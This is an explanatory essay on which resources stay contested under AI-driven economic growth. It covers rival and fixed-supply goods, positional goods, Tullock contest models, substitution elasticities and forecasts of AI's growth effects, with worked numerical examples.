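# Which resources stay contested when AI drives economic growth

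## Rivalry, scarcity and growth: the basic ideas

Economic growth is a rise in the quantity of goods and services a society produces. It matters for conflict because people can gain from a growing total without taking from one another. AI could make output grow much faster than it ever has if machines come to do most work and build more machines. But some things people want do not grow with output. Land near a given city is limited, nobody has more than twenty-four hours of attention in a day, and a state has one government at a time. Whether AI-driven growth would calm struggles over resources therefore depends on which resources they are and what people want them for.

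### Rival goods and scarce goods

A good is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others. An acre planted with wheat cannot also hold a solar farm, and while one company is using a computer chip's full capacity, no other company can use it. Ideas are nonrival because, once someone has discovered them, everyone can use them at the same time without using them up. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) gives drug designs and chip architectures as examples. An AI service combines rival and nonrival goods. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call the answer to a query "a non-rival packet of information, not a widget", but the chip time and electricity used to produce it are rival.

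Rivalry is separate from excludability. A good is excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it. A house is both rival and excludable. Fish in the open sea are rival, but hardly anyone can be kept away from them, so boats race to catch them first. A patent makes a nonrival drug formula excludable. When companies fight over a patent, they are fighting over the right to charge for the formula, which all of them could use at once.

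A rival good can be free when there is more of it than people want, and growth can then make it scarce, though it was rival all along. Radio spectrum was already rival in 1850, since two transmitters on one frequency in one town would have drowned each other out, but nobody owned a transmitter. By the 1920s American broadcasters were interfering with each other. Congress set up a licensing commission in 1927, and since 1994 the US government has auctioned licences for large sums. Orbital slots were likewise worth nothing before the space age. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator keeps pace with the turning Earth, so a fixed dish can stay pointed at it. Satellites on that ring must keep some distance from one another to avoid interference, which limits how many can serve the same region on the same frequencies.

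The effects of scarcity depend on whether anyone can make more of the scarce good. Chips, solar panels and robots are reproducible goods, because investors build more factories when more people want them. The supply of a fixed-supply good can increase only slightly or not at all, however much people will pay. The distinction is not sharp. For example, engineers cannot add frequencies to the radio spectrum, but they have fitted far more traffic into the existing ones.

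### Positive-sum, constant-sum and negative-sum

A situation is constant-sum if whatever one side gains, the other loses. It is positive-sum if some available outcome would leave all sides better off than they are now. A struggle is negative-sum if it uses up or destroys part of what the parties are fighting over.

These labels describe how people interact over a resource, not the resource itself, so it is a mistake to say that "land is zero-sum", as people often do. For example, two herders might share a pasture of fixed acreage. If the amount of grass is also fixed and each wants as much of it as possible, dividing it is constant-sum. If they dig a well that doubles the grass, both can gain. They can also both gain without a well if one wants the grass and the other mainly wants firewood from the edge of the field. If they burn the field while fighting over it, the struggle is negative-sum,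 even if they could have struck a good bargain.

Whether a party gains from growth can depend on whether it cares about amounts or shares. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and two parties, A and B, receive 50 each. Output then rises to 1,000, while A's share falls from 50 to 10 percent, so A receives 100 units and B receives 900. A has gained if it cares about its amount, which has doubled, but has lost badly if it cares about its share. With output up tenfold, A's amount falls only if its share drops below 5 percent. But shares always add up to 100 percent, so two parties who care only about shares are in a constant-sum situation at any rate of growth.

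Whether A cares about amounts or shares can determine whether A prefers to fight. Suppose A has 100 of the 1,000 units and could fight to get half of what remains, but the fighting would destroy 850 units. A would end up with 75. If A cares about amounts, it prefers peace. If it cares only about shares, it prefers to fight, because its share would rise from 10% to 50%.

Few people care only about how much they have or only about their share of the total. Some goods, which economists call positional, are worth more or less to their holder depending on how much of them others have, so the holder cares about their share. Shares also matter in a less obvious way. Suppose growth raises A's wealth from 50 units to 100 and B's from 50 to 900. A can now buy more of the things the economy makes more of. But if A wants a particular house by the water, A must bid with 100 units against B's 900, when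 they used to have 50 each. A can lose that auction even with no interest in outranking the neighbours.

### How AI could speed up growth

At present, a firm that keeps buying machines soon runs short of people to work them. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, with values below 1 meaning the two are hard to swap and values above 1 meaning they are easy to swap. Trammell and Korinek put the present figure for machines and labour at no more than 1. At that level, the scarcer input limits output, and that input is labour because investment adds machines every year but not workers. Developed economies have kept growing since the Industrial Revolution by making each worker more productive, at about 2 percent a year.

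Now let machines do the workers' jobs. In the simplest case a machine is a perfect replacement for a worker, and output is

Y = mK + wL

where K is the number of machines, L the number of workers, and m and w are what one machine and one worker produce in a year. If we count output in machines, m is the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. Say that there are 100 machines, that each builds 0.3 of a machine a year after wear and tear, and that the owners put all of it into new machines. After one year there are 130, after two years 169, and after ten years nearly 1,400. Nobody had to raise, hire or train a worker for any of this. Real owners would consume part of the output, which slows the process but does not stop it as long as m is high enough. And if engineers also raise m, the growth rate itself goes up. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration the robots double their numbers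 in one year and triple them in the next.

Labour's income share, the fraction of total income that goes to workers, is wL divided by (mK + wL). This share falls towards zero as K grows. In this simple case w stays constant, so workers earn the same as before in an economy many times larger. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall in other cases. If people stay even slightly different from machines, plentiful machines make human work more valuable and wages rise fast. Wages can also fall, for instance if investors move equipment from human workers to robots that use it better.

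Full automation means that machines can do all work, including building more machines. Automating research alone is a less certain source of growth. A discovery is nonrival and can raise output everywhere, but discoveries also get harder to make. On an estimate that Trammell and Korinek discuss, automated research combined with human-run production would not sustain even steady exponential growth unless the population kept growing. They also note that the returns to research may be much better in chips and software, and that automated researchers might invent the machines that automate everything else. In most of the cases they model where both research and production are automated, growth accelerates without limit.

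Trammell and Korinek take seriously the limits that a finite planet places on growth, but think they would take effect late. Natural resources now account for less than 5 percent of income. If that share held at 5 percent under full automation, long-run growth would equal productivity growth divided by 0.05, so a 1 percent yearly improvement in technology would support 20 percent growth. This calculation assumes that the share stays constant. If resources were hard enough to replace, they would eventually cap output, and their owners would collect a rising share of income.

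None of this was visible in the economic data when Trammell and Korinek revised their review in September 2025. Machines and labour were still hard to substitute for each other, and growth was not rising. Trammell and Korinek add that if the acceleration starts in research, the usual statistics would give little warning of it.

### What forecasters expect

AI Frontiers collected forecasts in which AI adds anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to yearly growth over the next decade. Some of the spread comes from inputs rather than theory. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers that apply the same formula. Daron Acemoglu gets about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel get 0.5 to 1.3.

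Those two figures appear in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which also reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 percent a year, slightly above the official baselines. When asked to suppose that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, experts as a whole raised their forecast to around 4 percent, and the economists among them raised theirs to 3.5 percent. Most of the disagreement among experts was about how very capable AI would affect the economy, with less about how soon it would arrive.

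Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, illustrate that split. They believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they still regard 4 to 5 percent growth as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. In their view, double-digit growth requires several conditions to hold at once, including that automation reaches the entire economy quickly and that people keep spending their money on what machines make, rather than on scarce physical inputs or on services they want from a human being. They calculate that growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles output in 15 years, while growth of 16.6 percent multiplies it by ten, the jump from 100 to 1,000 in the example above. At 2 percent, that jump takes about 116 years.

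In September 2026, economists at the AI developer Anthropic published three scenarios for the United States in 2030, without assigning probabilities to them (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*). They chose the inputs in the upper rows of the table and used their model to calculate the lower rows.

| United States in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
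|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Part of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's income share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
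| Total labour income compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

Even the extreme case falls well short of full automation. Korinek and colleagues let AI do only cognitive work and leave out any rapid advance in robotics, so the 15 percent figure doesn't include the effect of machines that build machines. They also leave out politics, financial crises and catastrophes. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion, reports that some outside reviewers saw the extreme case as a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

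Workers in the extreme scenario are in something like A's position, except that they only break even. Their share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so their total earnings barely change. The central point of Tabarrok (2026), *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, is that a much smaller share need not mean less income. But total pay in the cognitive occupations falls by 31 percent, while total pay for everyone else rises by nearly the same sum. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would fully compensate the cognitive occupations and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent better off. The situation is therefore positive-sum by the definition above, since there is an outcome that suits everybody. The transfer may not happen, however, and Korinek and colleagues know of none that large in response to a new technology.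 Tabarrok finds this too gloomy, because over ten years many accountants will retire and many young people will train as nurses instead, and because US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, during a slump.

The finding that workers break even also depends partly on an assumption about how readily investors can add machines and computing power when returns rise. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with other values for this assumption. Their results imply that total labour income ends up about a sixth lower than it would have been without AI if capital is slow to expand, and about a sixth higher if investors can add capital without limit at the usual rate of return.

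## Positional goods and contests

If workers' pay holds steady while the owners of capital grow richer, the workers can still buy manufactured goods but may be outbid for a waterfront house, like A in the earlier example. Many economists and philosophers call such a house a positional good. They also use the term for university degrees, interview suits, prestige and political power, which growth affects in quite different ways.

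### Hirsch's two kinds of scarcity

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which tried to explain why rich societies still argue so much about who gets what. Growth first brings people food, clothing and shelter, and one family can have more of these without another having less. People then want suburban homes, holiday land and leading jobs, which growth cannot bring to everyone. Hirsch expected conflict over distribution to return at that point.

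Hirsch never defined positional goods precisely, and later writers defined them in incompatible ways. Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025) reconstructs a definition from Hirsch's book. On this reading, positional goods are scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

The limit can be physical, since nobody can produce another Rembrandt or another mile of natural coast. It can also be social, in two ways that Hirsch described. A status symbol pleases its owner because few others have one, so mass-producing it would remove the reason people buy it. Other goods are enjoyed for their own sake but spoiled by crowding. A beach loses what its first visitors came for once ten thousand tourists discover it, even though the sand and water are the same.

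When too many people want such a good, the outcome depends on who controls access. If nobody does, the good gets crowded. A suburb at the edge of a town offers open country until builders put another suburb beyond it. If owners can keep people out, the good goes to the highest bidder, as holiday land does. Employers filling leading jobs ask for more and more education, so applicants spend extra years studying for posts that once required less. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. In the markets for holiday land and leading jobs, access depends on a person's position in some other ranking, usually of income or qualifications, which is presumably why Hirsch chose the word "positional".

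### Goods that need someone on the losing side

In *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, Pagano objects that Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for two different kinds of goods. The first kind includes scarce goods such as a natural resort, which a visitor could enjoy just as well, or better, if nobody else existed, and which people with equal means could share equally. The second includes power, which nobody can exercise unless somebody else obeys. Pagano keeps the term for the second kind, where one party's positive consumption always comes with another party's negative consumption.

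Robinson Crusoe and Friday illustrate the difference between private, public and positional goods. If Crusoe eats a loaf of bread, he consumes +1 and Friday 0. If he lights a beacon that guides both of them home, each consumes +1. If he holds one unit of rank over Friday, he consumes +1 and Friday −1. Crusoe could have bread and a beacon before Friday arrived, but not rank, which requires another person.

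People tend to produce too much of a positional good because they do not bear the loss it causes others. Suppose a unit of rank is worth 5 to Crusoe, costs 2 to produce and does 4 worth of harm to Friday. Crusoe gains 3 by producing it, so he goes ahead, even though together he and Friday lose 1.

Vatiero's *The Institutional Microeconomics of Positional Goods* describes an early case in the Tuscan town of San Gimignano, where medieval families built about eighty towers to display their power rather than to live in. Any standing a family gained by building higher was matched by its neighbours' loss, but the families still had to pay for the stone and labour.

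The same good can be positional for some people and not for others. Pagano's example is national security, which all citizens of a country share. But if one country's added security makes a rival less secure, security is positional between the two, and both may spend heavily on arms without becoming safer.

### Goods that people judge by comparison

The economist Robert Frank uses the term more loosely, for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of their kind. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank 2005) describes a choice between a house of 4,000 square feet where everyone else has 6,000, and one of 3,000 square feet where everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one. Frank concludes that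 housing is a positional good and holiday time is much less so.

An externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction brings to people outside it. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank 2004) defines a positional externality as one that occurs when someone's purchase changes the standard by which others' goods are judged. If some applicants for a job buy tailored suits, the other applicants look worse in suits that were good enough before. Everyone may then buy a tailored suit, and everyone has the same chance of getting the job as at the start.

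People can compete for positional goods without envying anyone. Frank points out that a 2,500-pound Honda Civic became riskier to drive once it shared the road with 6,000-pound vehicles. Parents who don't care how their house compares with others may still strain their budget to buy a more expensive one, because better schools in the United States tend to be in areas where houses cost more.

Philosophers mostly follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who in 2006 defined positional goods as goods whose value to their possessor depends on the possessor's place in the distribution. Their main examples are education, legal representation and political influence. Their definition only partly overlaps with Frank's usage. Tyssedal gives the example of someone who enjoys their headphones less after trying a better pair. The comparison lowers the headphones' value regardless of the owner's rank among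 headphone owners. Health, conversely, has some positional value under Brighouse and Swift's definition because a healthy applicant has an edge over a sick one, even though people mainly want health for its own sake.

### Four test cases

| | Is supply fixed or nearly so? | Does one party's gain put another below zero? | Does its worth depend on what others have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeside plot, wanted for swimming | Yes | No | No |
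| Ordinary university degree | No | Partly, in the job market | Yes, in the job market |
| Largest house in the street | Yes | Yes, in rank | Yes |
| Seat in parliament | Nearly | Yes, so far as it gives power over others | Yes |

Hirsch counts the lakeside plot as a positional good, but Pagano does not. Its owner can enjoy swimming just as much if the neighbours own plots too, at least until the lake gets crowded. People compete only over who gets a plot, and that competition eases if a new road makes another lake accessible.

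A country can keep increasing the supply of university degrees by opening more universities, but the advantage a degree gives in the job market shrinks as other applicants get one. Degrees are only partly positional, because graduates keep what they learned no matter how many other people get degrees. The supply of degrees from the few most famous universities, however, is nearly fixed.

Builders can put up any number of large houses, but only one house in a street can be the largest. If growth lets every household double its floor area, they all have more room, but the houses' ranking by size stays the same. Similarly, if a parliament expands from 100 seats to 200, a party that goes from 40 seats to 80 has no more say over legislation than before.

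Fixed supply and positionality need separate names because they limit what growth can do in different ways. "Fixed-supply good", a term close to one Tyssedal suggests for Hirsch's class, means only that nobody can make much more of the good. "Positional good" can then mean a good whose worth to its holder depends on how much of it others have. Growth can help with a good that is in fixed supply but not positional by providing substitutes, and the competition ends once everybody has enough. If a good is positional but reproducible, people keep competing for it even when growth provides plenty.

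Tyssedal goes further and treats fixed supply as the more basic idea. Many goods that philosophers call positional are valuable because they help people get something in fixed supply, as education helps people get good jobs. Brighouse and Swift hold that taking some of a positional good from those who have the most benefits everyone else in at least one respect, even if nobody receives what was taken. Tyssedal replies with the example of a society with ten people and three attractive jobs. If the three best-educated people lose some of their education but still rank highest, they still get the jobs. If all ten end up with the same education, employers must choose in some other way, and seven people still don't get an attractive job.

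Tyssedal is right about the jobs, but the example leaves out the time spent on education. If all ten people studied two years less, the same three would get the jobs and everyone would save two years. Also, not every positional good depends on something in fixed supply. Tyssedal concedes in a note that a court's verdict is hard to describe as a scarce good, though each side wants a better lawyer than the other. Similarly, a country that fears invasion needs more arms than its neighbour even if no particular piece of land is at stake.

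### How positional spending crowds out other spending

Frank's main complaint about positional goods is that they draw time and money away from goods that people judge less by comparison. In an invented example, two households each start with a modest house and a well-being of 10 points. Either can work longer to build a larger house, losing 3 points for the free time given up and gaining 1 for the extra room. If only one builds, it gains another 4 points for having the larger house, and the other household loses 4.

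| | B keeps the modest house | B builds a larger house |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the modest house | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| A builds a larger house | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

If B keeps the modest house, A gets 12 points by building and 10 by not building. If B builds, A gets 8 by building and 6 by not building. So A builds either way. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 8 each when they could have had 10.

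This happens only because the households compare their houses more than their free time, a condition that Frank stresses. Suppose that having less free time than the other household also subtracts 4 points, and having more adds 4. If A alone builds, A now ends up with 8 points instead of 12, so A no longer gains by building. Frank applies the same reasoning to armaments. A country may lose its independence if it has fewer weapons than its rival, whereas having fewer consumer goods may cause some discomfort. Governments therefore buy too many weapons and leave too little for consumption.

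How much this happens in practice is harder to say. Frank reports that the median new house in the United States grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that standard theories predict from incomes. Frank attributes this to the richest households building bigger houses, which changed what the households just below them thought acceptable, and so on down the income scale. Frank and two colleagues also compared 181 American school districts, measuring inequality as the ratio of family earnings at the 95th percentile to median family earnings. Each one-point rise in this ratio was associated with a median house price about $38,000 higher, after adjusting for median income and some other differences.

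The price data support Frank's account less than the house sizes do. Rich families who bid for the same land as everyone else will raise its price even if nobody compares houses, which is Hirsch's mechanism rather than Frank's. Floor area is easier to produce than land, so Hirsch's mechanism explains the larger houses less well. Other changes in those decades, such as in mortgage lending, might also have contributed to the increase in size.

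### Zero-sum or win-lose

Drissen argues in *A Losing Game* that positional competition is hardly ever strictly zero-sum once "positional" refers to what a good is worth to people, because the gains and losses rarely add up to exactly zero. Hirsch called it a zero-sum game, and many later writers repeat this. If Ana and Ben both want to lead their party, and Ana has dreamed of the job all her life while Ben is only mildly interested, her gain from winning is larger than his loss. In the table above, if only A builds, A gains 2 points and B loses 4. Drissen would call such competitions "win-lose", because one side gains only if another loses, but not necessarily by the same amount.

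One could defend the older term by separating status from everything that comes with it. A party has one top position, and if Ana moves up a place, somebody else moves down. Drissen accepts that this may be zero-sum, but replies that nobody holds status on its own. It comes with a house, a job or a salary, which people value to different degrees and also for reasons other than status.

"Win-lose" better describes what people gain and lose, while "constant-sum" still fits things one can count, such as seats, ranks and percentage shares. The difference matters for conflict because a win-lose contest can leave room for a deal. If Ana wants the leadership much more than Ben does, she can offer him the finance portfolio if he steps aside, and both may prefer that to a fight. They could not make such a deal if each cared only about outranking the other.

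"Win-lose" is also incomplete, because positional competition can leave everyone worse off. In the table, both households would move from 8 points each to 10 if they agreed to stop competing, because they would get back the free time that the competition used up. Drissen's claim that in positional competition nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off is true of places in a ranking, but not of the households' points.

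### The Tullock contest

Economists have a standard way to calculate how much such a struggle uses up. A contest is a competition in which each side spends resources to raise its chance or share of a prize. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, lists lawsuits, wars, lobbying and election advertising among the examples. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a formula for a player's chance of winning:

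xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

Here xᵢ is what player i spends, n is the number of players, and r measures how decisive spending is. If r is 0, spending makes no difference and the prize goes to someone at random. If r is 1, a player's chance equals their share of total spending, as in a raffle. If r is very large, whoever spends most is almost certain to win. Whatever r is, the losers don't get their money back.

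Now take two equal players and a prize worth Q. One spends x and the other spends y. The first player's expected gain is

Q · xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ) − x

It pays this player to spend more until one extra unit of spending adds only one unit to the expected prize. By calculus, an extra unit adds

Q · r · xʳ⁻¹ · yʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)²

Since the players are equal, look for the point where both spend the same, so that y = x. The top of the fraction becomes Q · r · x²ʳ⁻¹ and the bottom becomes 4x²ʳ, which leaves rQ / 4x. This equals 1 when

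x = rQ / 4

With r = 1, each player spends a quarter of the prize's value, so together they spend half of it. If the prize is 100, each spends 25 for an even chance of winning and comes out 25 ahead on average. Neither player can do better by changing only their own spending. For example, a player who raises it to 30 wins 54.5 percent of the time but comes out only 24.5 ahead on average. With r = 2, each spends 50, so together they spend the prize's full value and neither gains anything on average.

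The formula stops working when r is above 2. At r = 3, it would have each player spend 75 for an even chance at 100, so either would do better to stay out. But if one stays out, the other can win with a tiny sum, and the first would then gain by coming back in. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that the players then choose their spending at random, with probabilities that give neither a reason to change. Their combined spending never exceeds the value of the prize on average, and it equals that value if they can choose any amount.

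Laboratory results come fairly close to the theory. In experiments by Millner and Pratt, which Baye and colleagues discuss, pairs of people competed for 8 dollars. With r = 1, each player spent 2.24 dollars on average, where the formula gives 2, so together they used up 56 percent of the prize instead of 50. With r = 3, they used up 84 percent.

The players would be better off if they agreed to spend nothing and tossed a coin. With r = 1 and a prize of 100, each would then expect 50 instead of 25. So even a contest over something that only one side can have is positive-sum in the sense defined earlier. But if one player keeps the agreement, the other can take the whole prize by spending very little, so somebody has to enforce it.

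### What growth does to a contest

Equilibrium spending is rQ / 4, so it rises in proportion to the prize.

| Prize | r | Each player spends | Total used up | Each player's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 25 | 50 (50%) | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 250 | 500 (50%) | 250 |
| 100 | 2 | 50 | 100 (100%) | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 1,000 (100%) | 0 |

If the prize grows tenfold, the players spend ten times as much competing for it and waste the same fraction of its value. With r = 1, they still benefit from growth because their expected gain also rises tenfold. With r = 2, they gain nothing from growth, however large the prize becomes.

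Adding players to a contest also increases the total waste. In Corchón's survey, n equal players together use up r(n − 1)/n of the prize. With r = 1, that is half the prize for two players, 80 percent for five and 90 percent for ten, even though each player spends less as the number rises.

People enter a contest only if they expect to gain at least as much as they could earn elsewhere. With r = 1, each of n players expects to gain Q / n², where Q is the prize. If productive work pays 4 and the prize is 100, five people enter, because 100 divided by 25 is 4, and together they use up 80 percent of the prize's value. If growth multiplies both numbers by ten, neither the number of players nor that percentage changes. If only the prize grows tenfold, about sixteen people enter and use up 94 percent. If only productive income grows tenfold, to 40, a second player would not enter, because they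 would expect to gain just 25. Growth therefore reduces the number of players and the share of the prize they use up when it raises productive income faster than the value of the prize.

The fraction wasted can also fall when players divide a prize and each additional unit is worth less to them than the one before. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022) analyse this case in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*. If the value of a share rises with the square root of its size, a prize ten times larger draws only about 3.2 times the spending, and the fraction used up falls by about two thirds. They offer this as an explanation for the Tullock paradox, the puzzle of why lobbyists spend so little compared with the value of the favours they seek.

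The result holds only if effort is as burdensome to the players as before. If growth also makes them richer, they may spend money more readily, and then the fraction need not fall. The result also requires that people care less about each additional unit of the prize. That is plausible for money, but less so for sole control of something that a rival would otherwise control.

An agreement to stop is more complicated when players have unequal stakes. Suppose the prize is worth 300 to one player and 100 to the other, with r = 1. By Corchón's formulas, the keener player spends 56, the other spends 19, and the keener player wins three times out of four. The keener player's expected gain is 169, but a coin toss would give only 150, so this player would refuse the toss. The two could still avoid the contest if the keener player offered the other player 20 to withdraw. The keener player would then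 gain 280 instead of 169, and the other 20 instead of 6.

### Contest goods

AI could make the goods people use to compete with each other much cheaper. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), a Forethought essay by the economist Philip Trammell, calls goods "contest goods" if their value depends on how much one has compared with others. Examples are military equipment, hacking and cybersecurity, legal services, and marketing. If machines supply these in vast quantities, society could spend either a larger or a smaller share of its income on them.

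In the essay's central case, only relative use matters. Suppose each side in a lawsuit uses 100 hours of legal work and would pay 1,000 dollars for 1 percent more, so an extra hour is worth 1,000 dollars. If both sides use 200 hours, 1 percent more takes two hours, and an extra hour is worth only 500 dollars. The price of an hour halves as the number of hours doubles, so each side's legal bill is unchanged. Spending on such contest goods stays a constant share of income as their supply grows.

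The Tullock formula gives the same result. If a unit of effort costs half as much, each player buys twice as many units and still spends rQ / 4. With cheap AI lawyers, lawsuits would then be longer but cost as much as before.

The share of the economy spent on a contest falls if more effort eventually stops making a difference. Forethought suggests that lawsuits might work this way. Once both sides have searched every precedent and answered every argument, the outcome depends mainly on who has the better case, and another thousand hours of work would change little. Legal spending would then shrink as a share of the economy.

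Forethought concludes that military spending could take up an ever larger share of income if additional weapons do not lose value as they become plentiful. When armies are small, luck and terrain sometimes let the weaker side win. With very large forces, these accidents may average out, so that the side with more equipment wins almost every time. A small lead would then be worth as much between huge armies as between small ones.

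Corchón discusses a formula that fits this case well, in which the outcome depends on the difference in spending, not the ratio. Under that formula, a lead of ten tanks matters as much at 1,010 against 1,000 as at 20 against 10. Spending must still stop rising at some point, since no side gains by spending more than the prize is worth to it. That point comes early when the prize is a border village, but if the loser would lose everything it owns, each side may be willing to put most of its income into arms.

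Marketing and hacking are harder to classify. An advertisement can win customers from a competitor, but it can also tell people about a product they would not otherwise have bought, in which case nobody has to lose. With hacking, much depends on whether defenders can remove every flaw from a program. If they could, further attacks on it would be worthless and both sides could spend less. If there is always another flaw, and the side with more computing power can find it first, attackers and defenders would have the same reason to outspend each other as the two armies do.

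## When growth makes a fixed-supply good more valuable

A contest attracts more people if growth raises the value of the prize faster than the income they could earn elsewhere. If machines make much more of everything else, a prize that nobody can make more of, such as an acre beside a harbour, becomes more expensive relative to those goods. But its owner's share of all income may rise or fall, depending on how easily people can use other things in its place.

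### How the elasticity of substitution sets the shares

Economists often describe such cases with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution, s, is constant. Say that output Y comes from a fixed input F and from machines M:

Y = (a·F^q + b·M^q)^(1/q), where q = (s − 1)/s

The weights a and b reflect how much each input contributes. In a competitive market, a unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output. For F, calculus gives a·F^(q−1)·Y^(1−q). Multiplying by the quantity F gives the total income of F's owners, a·F^q·Y^(1−q). The owners of M receive b·M^q·Y^(1−q). The last factor is the same for both, so they divide income in the ratio

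a·F^q : b·M^q

Each input's share is therefore proportional to its weight times its quantity raised to the power (s − 1)/s. When s is 1, the formula for Y is undefined and economists instead use Y = F^a·M^b, but this rule for the shares still holds.

Suppose F starts with 5 percent of income and M with 95 percent, and M grows a hundredfold. If s is 0.5, the power is −1, so M's term shrinks from 95 to 0.95 while F's stays at 5. F's share rises to 5/5.95, or 84 percent. If s is 1, the power is zero and the shares don't change. If s is 2, the power is one half, so M's term grows tenfold to 950. F's share falls to 5/955, or about 0.5 percent.

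| After M has grown a hundredfold | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of F, measured in units of M | × 10,000 | × 100 | × 10 |
| F's share of income (5% before) | 84% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Total output | × 17 | × 79 | × 91 |
| Income of F's owners | × 282 | × 79 | × 9.6 |
| Income of M's owners | × 2.8 | × 79 | × 96 |

F becomes more expensive in every column, but its share rises only if its price goes up by a larger factor than the quantity of M. If s is 0.5, income from owning F grows much faster than output, so people have more reason to leave productive work and compete for F. If s is 2, that income grows much more slowly than output, and they have less reason to.

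The owners of F and the owners of M both gain in all three cases, but if s is 0.5, the gains to M's owners would not last as M kept growing. In that case, F's fixed supply keeps output below 20 times its original level. The combined income of M's owners peaks when M has grown 19-fold and falls below its starting level once M has grown more than about 360-fold.

Growth might stop before then. With s at 0.5, a machine earns less than 3 percent of its original return after the hundredfold increase, so investors would stop building machines much earlier unless machines also became much cheaper to make. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) makes a related point about labour's share of income. Even if machines replace workers easily, investors stop adding them once the return no longer covers depreciation plus the 3 to 5 percent a year that savers want in return for delaying spending.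 Capital's share might then settle at 60 or 70 percent instead of rising to 100. Rapid progress in AI could make investors stop sooner by making last year's machines obsolete. But returns need not fall that far if machines can build machines without people, as in the earlier example where each built 0.3 of a machine a year.

### When people have enough of everything else

The elasticity of substitution need not stay constant as people get richer. Trammell's Forethought essay has an example in which it changes because people satiate, that is, reach the point where more of a good adds almost nothing to their well-being:

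u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

Here u is well-being in points, K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can add at most 10 points and human services at most 1. L stays at 1 because more machines do not mean more people.

People get the most from their money when the last dollar they spend on each good adds the same amount of well-being. Prices are therefore proportional to the well-being that one more unit adds, which is 10e⁻ᴷ for machine-made goods and e⁻ᴸ, or 0.37, for human services. Spending on each good is its price times its quantity.

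| K | Spending on K | Spending on L | L's share of spending | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% | 6.95 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% | 10.56 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% | 10.63 |

Human services end up with nearly all the spending even though people's preferences don't change. When K doubles from 5 to 10, the value of one more machine-made good falls by a factor of about 150, so people spend far less on twice as many goods. L's share rises whenever doubling K cuts the value of another unit by more than half. If the value falls by exactly half, the shares stay constant, as they do in the formula when s is 1. Trammell notes that L's share eventually rises towards 100 percent in any such example if the well-being from machine-made goods has a ceiling.

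A good can take up a large share of spending while contributing little to well-being. At K = 10, people would lose 10 points of well-being without machine-made goods and 0.63 without human services, yet 99 percent of their spending goes to human services. The last doubling of K raised well-being by 0.07 points.

Most growth models leave out this possibility. They treat output as a single good that people can consume or turn into new machines, so a shortage of labour holds back both. In Trammell's version, machines can build more machines without human help, and only consumption still depends on people. Machine-made goods then multiply quickly, so people become satiated with them sooner.

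### The case for human labour

Human labour is a useful test because its supply per person is nearly fixed, and it now receives about 60 percent of income. Outside slavery, everyone owns their own labour, so a rise in its share of income would spread the gains more widely than a rise in the share going to harbour land.

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas expects spending to move towards the "relational sector", meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. One of Imas's examples is Starbucks, which has had the technology to automate coffee-making for years. The company tried running its cafés with fewer workers and more machines, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

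Part of the argument is Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Suppose a chair and a haircut each take an hour of work, so they cost the same. If machines then let a worker make ten chairs an hour, a haircut will cost as much as ten chairs, because barbers who earned less would leave to make chairs. Barbers are now better paid although they work no faster. If people don't cut back much on haircuts as the price rises, haircuts take up a growing share of spending.

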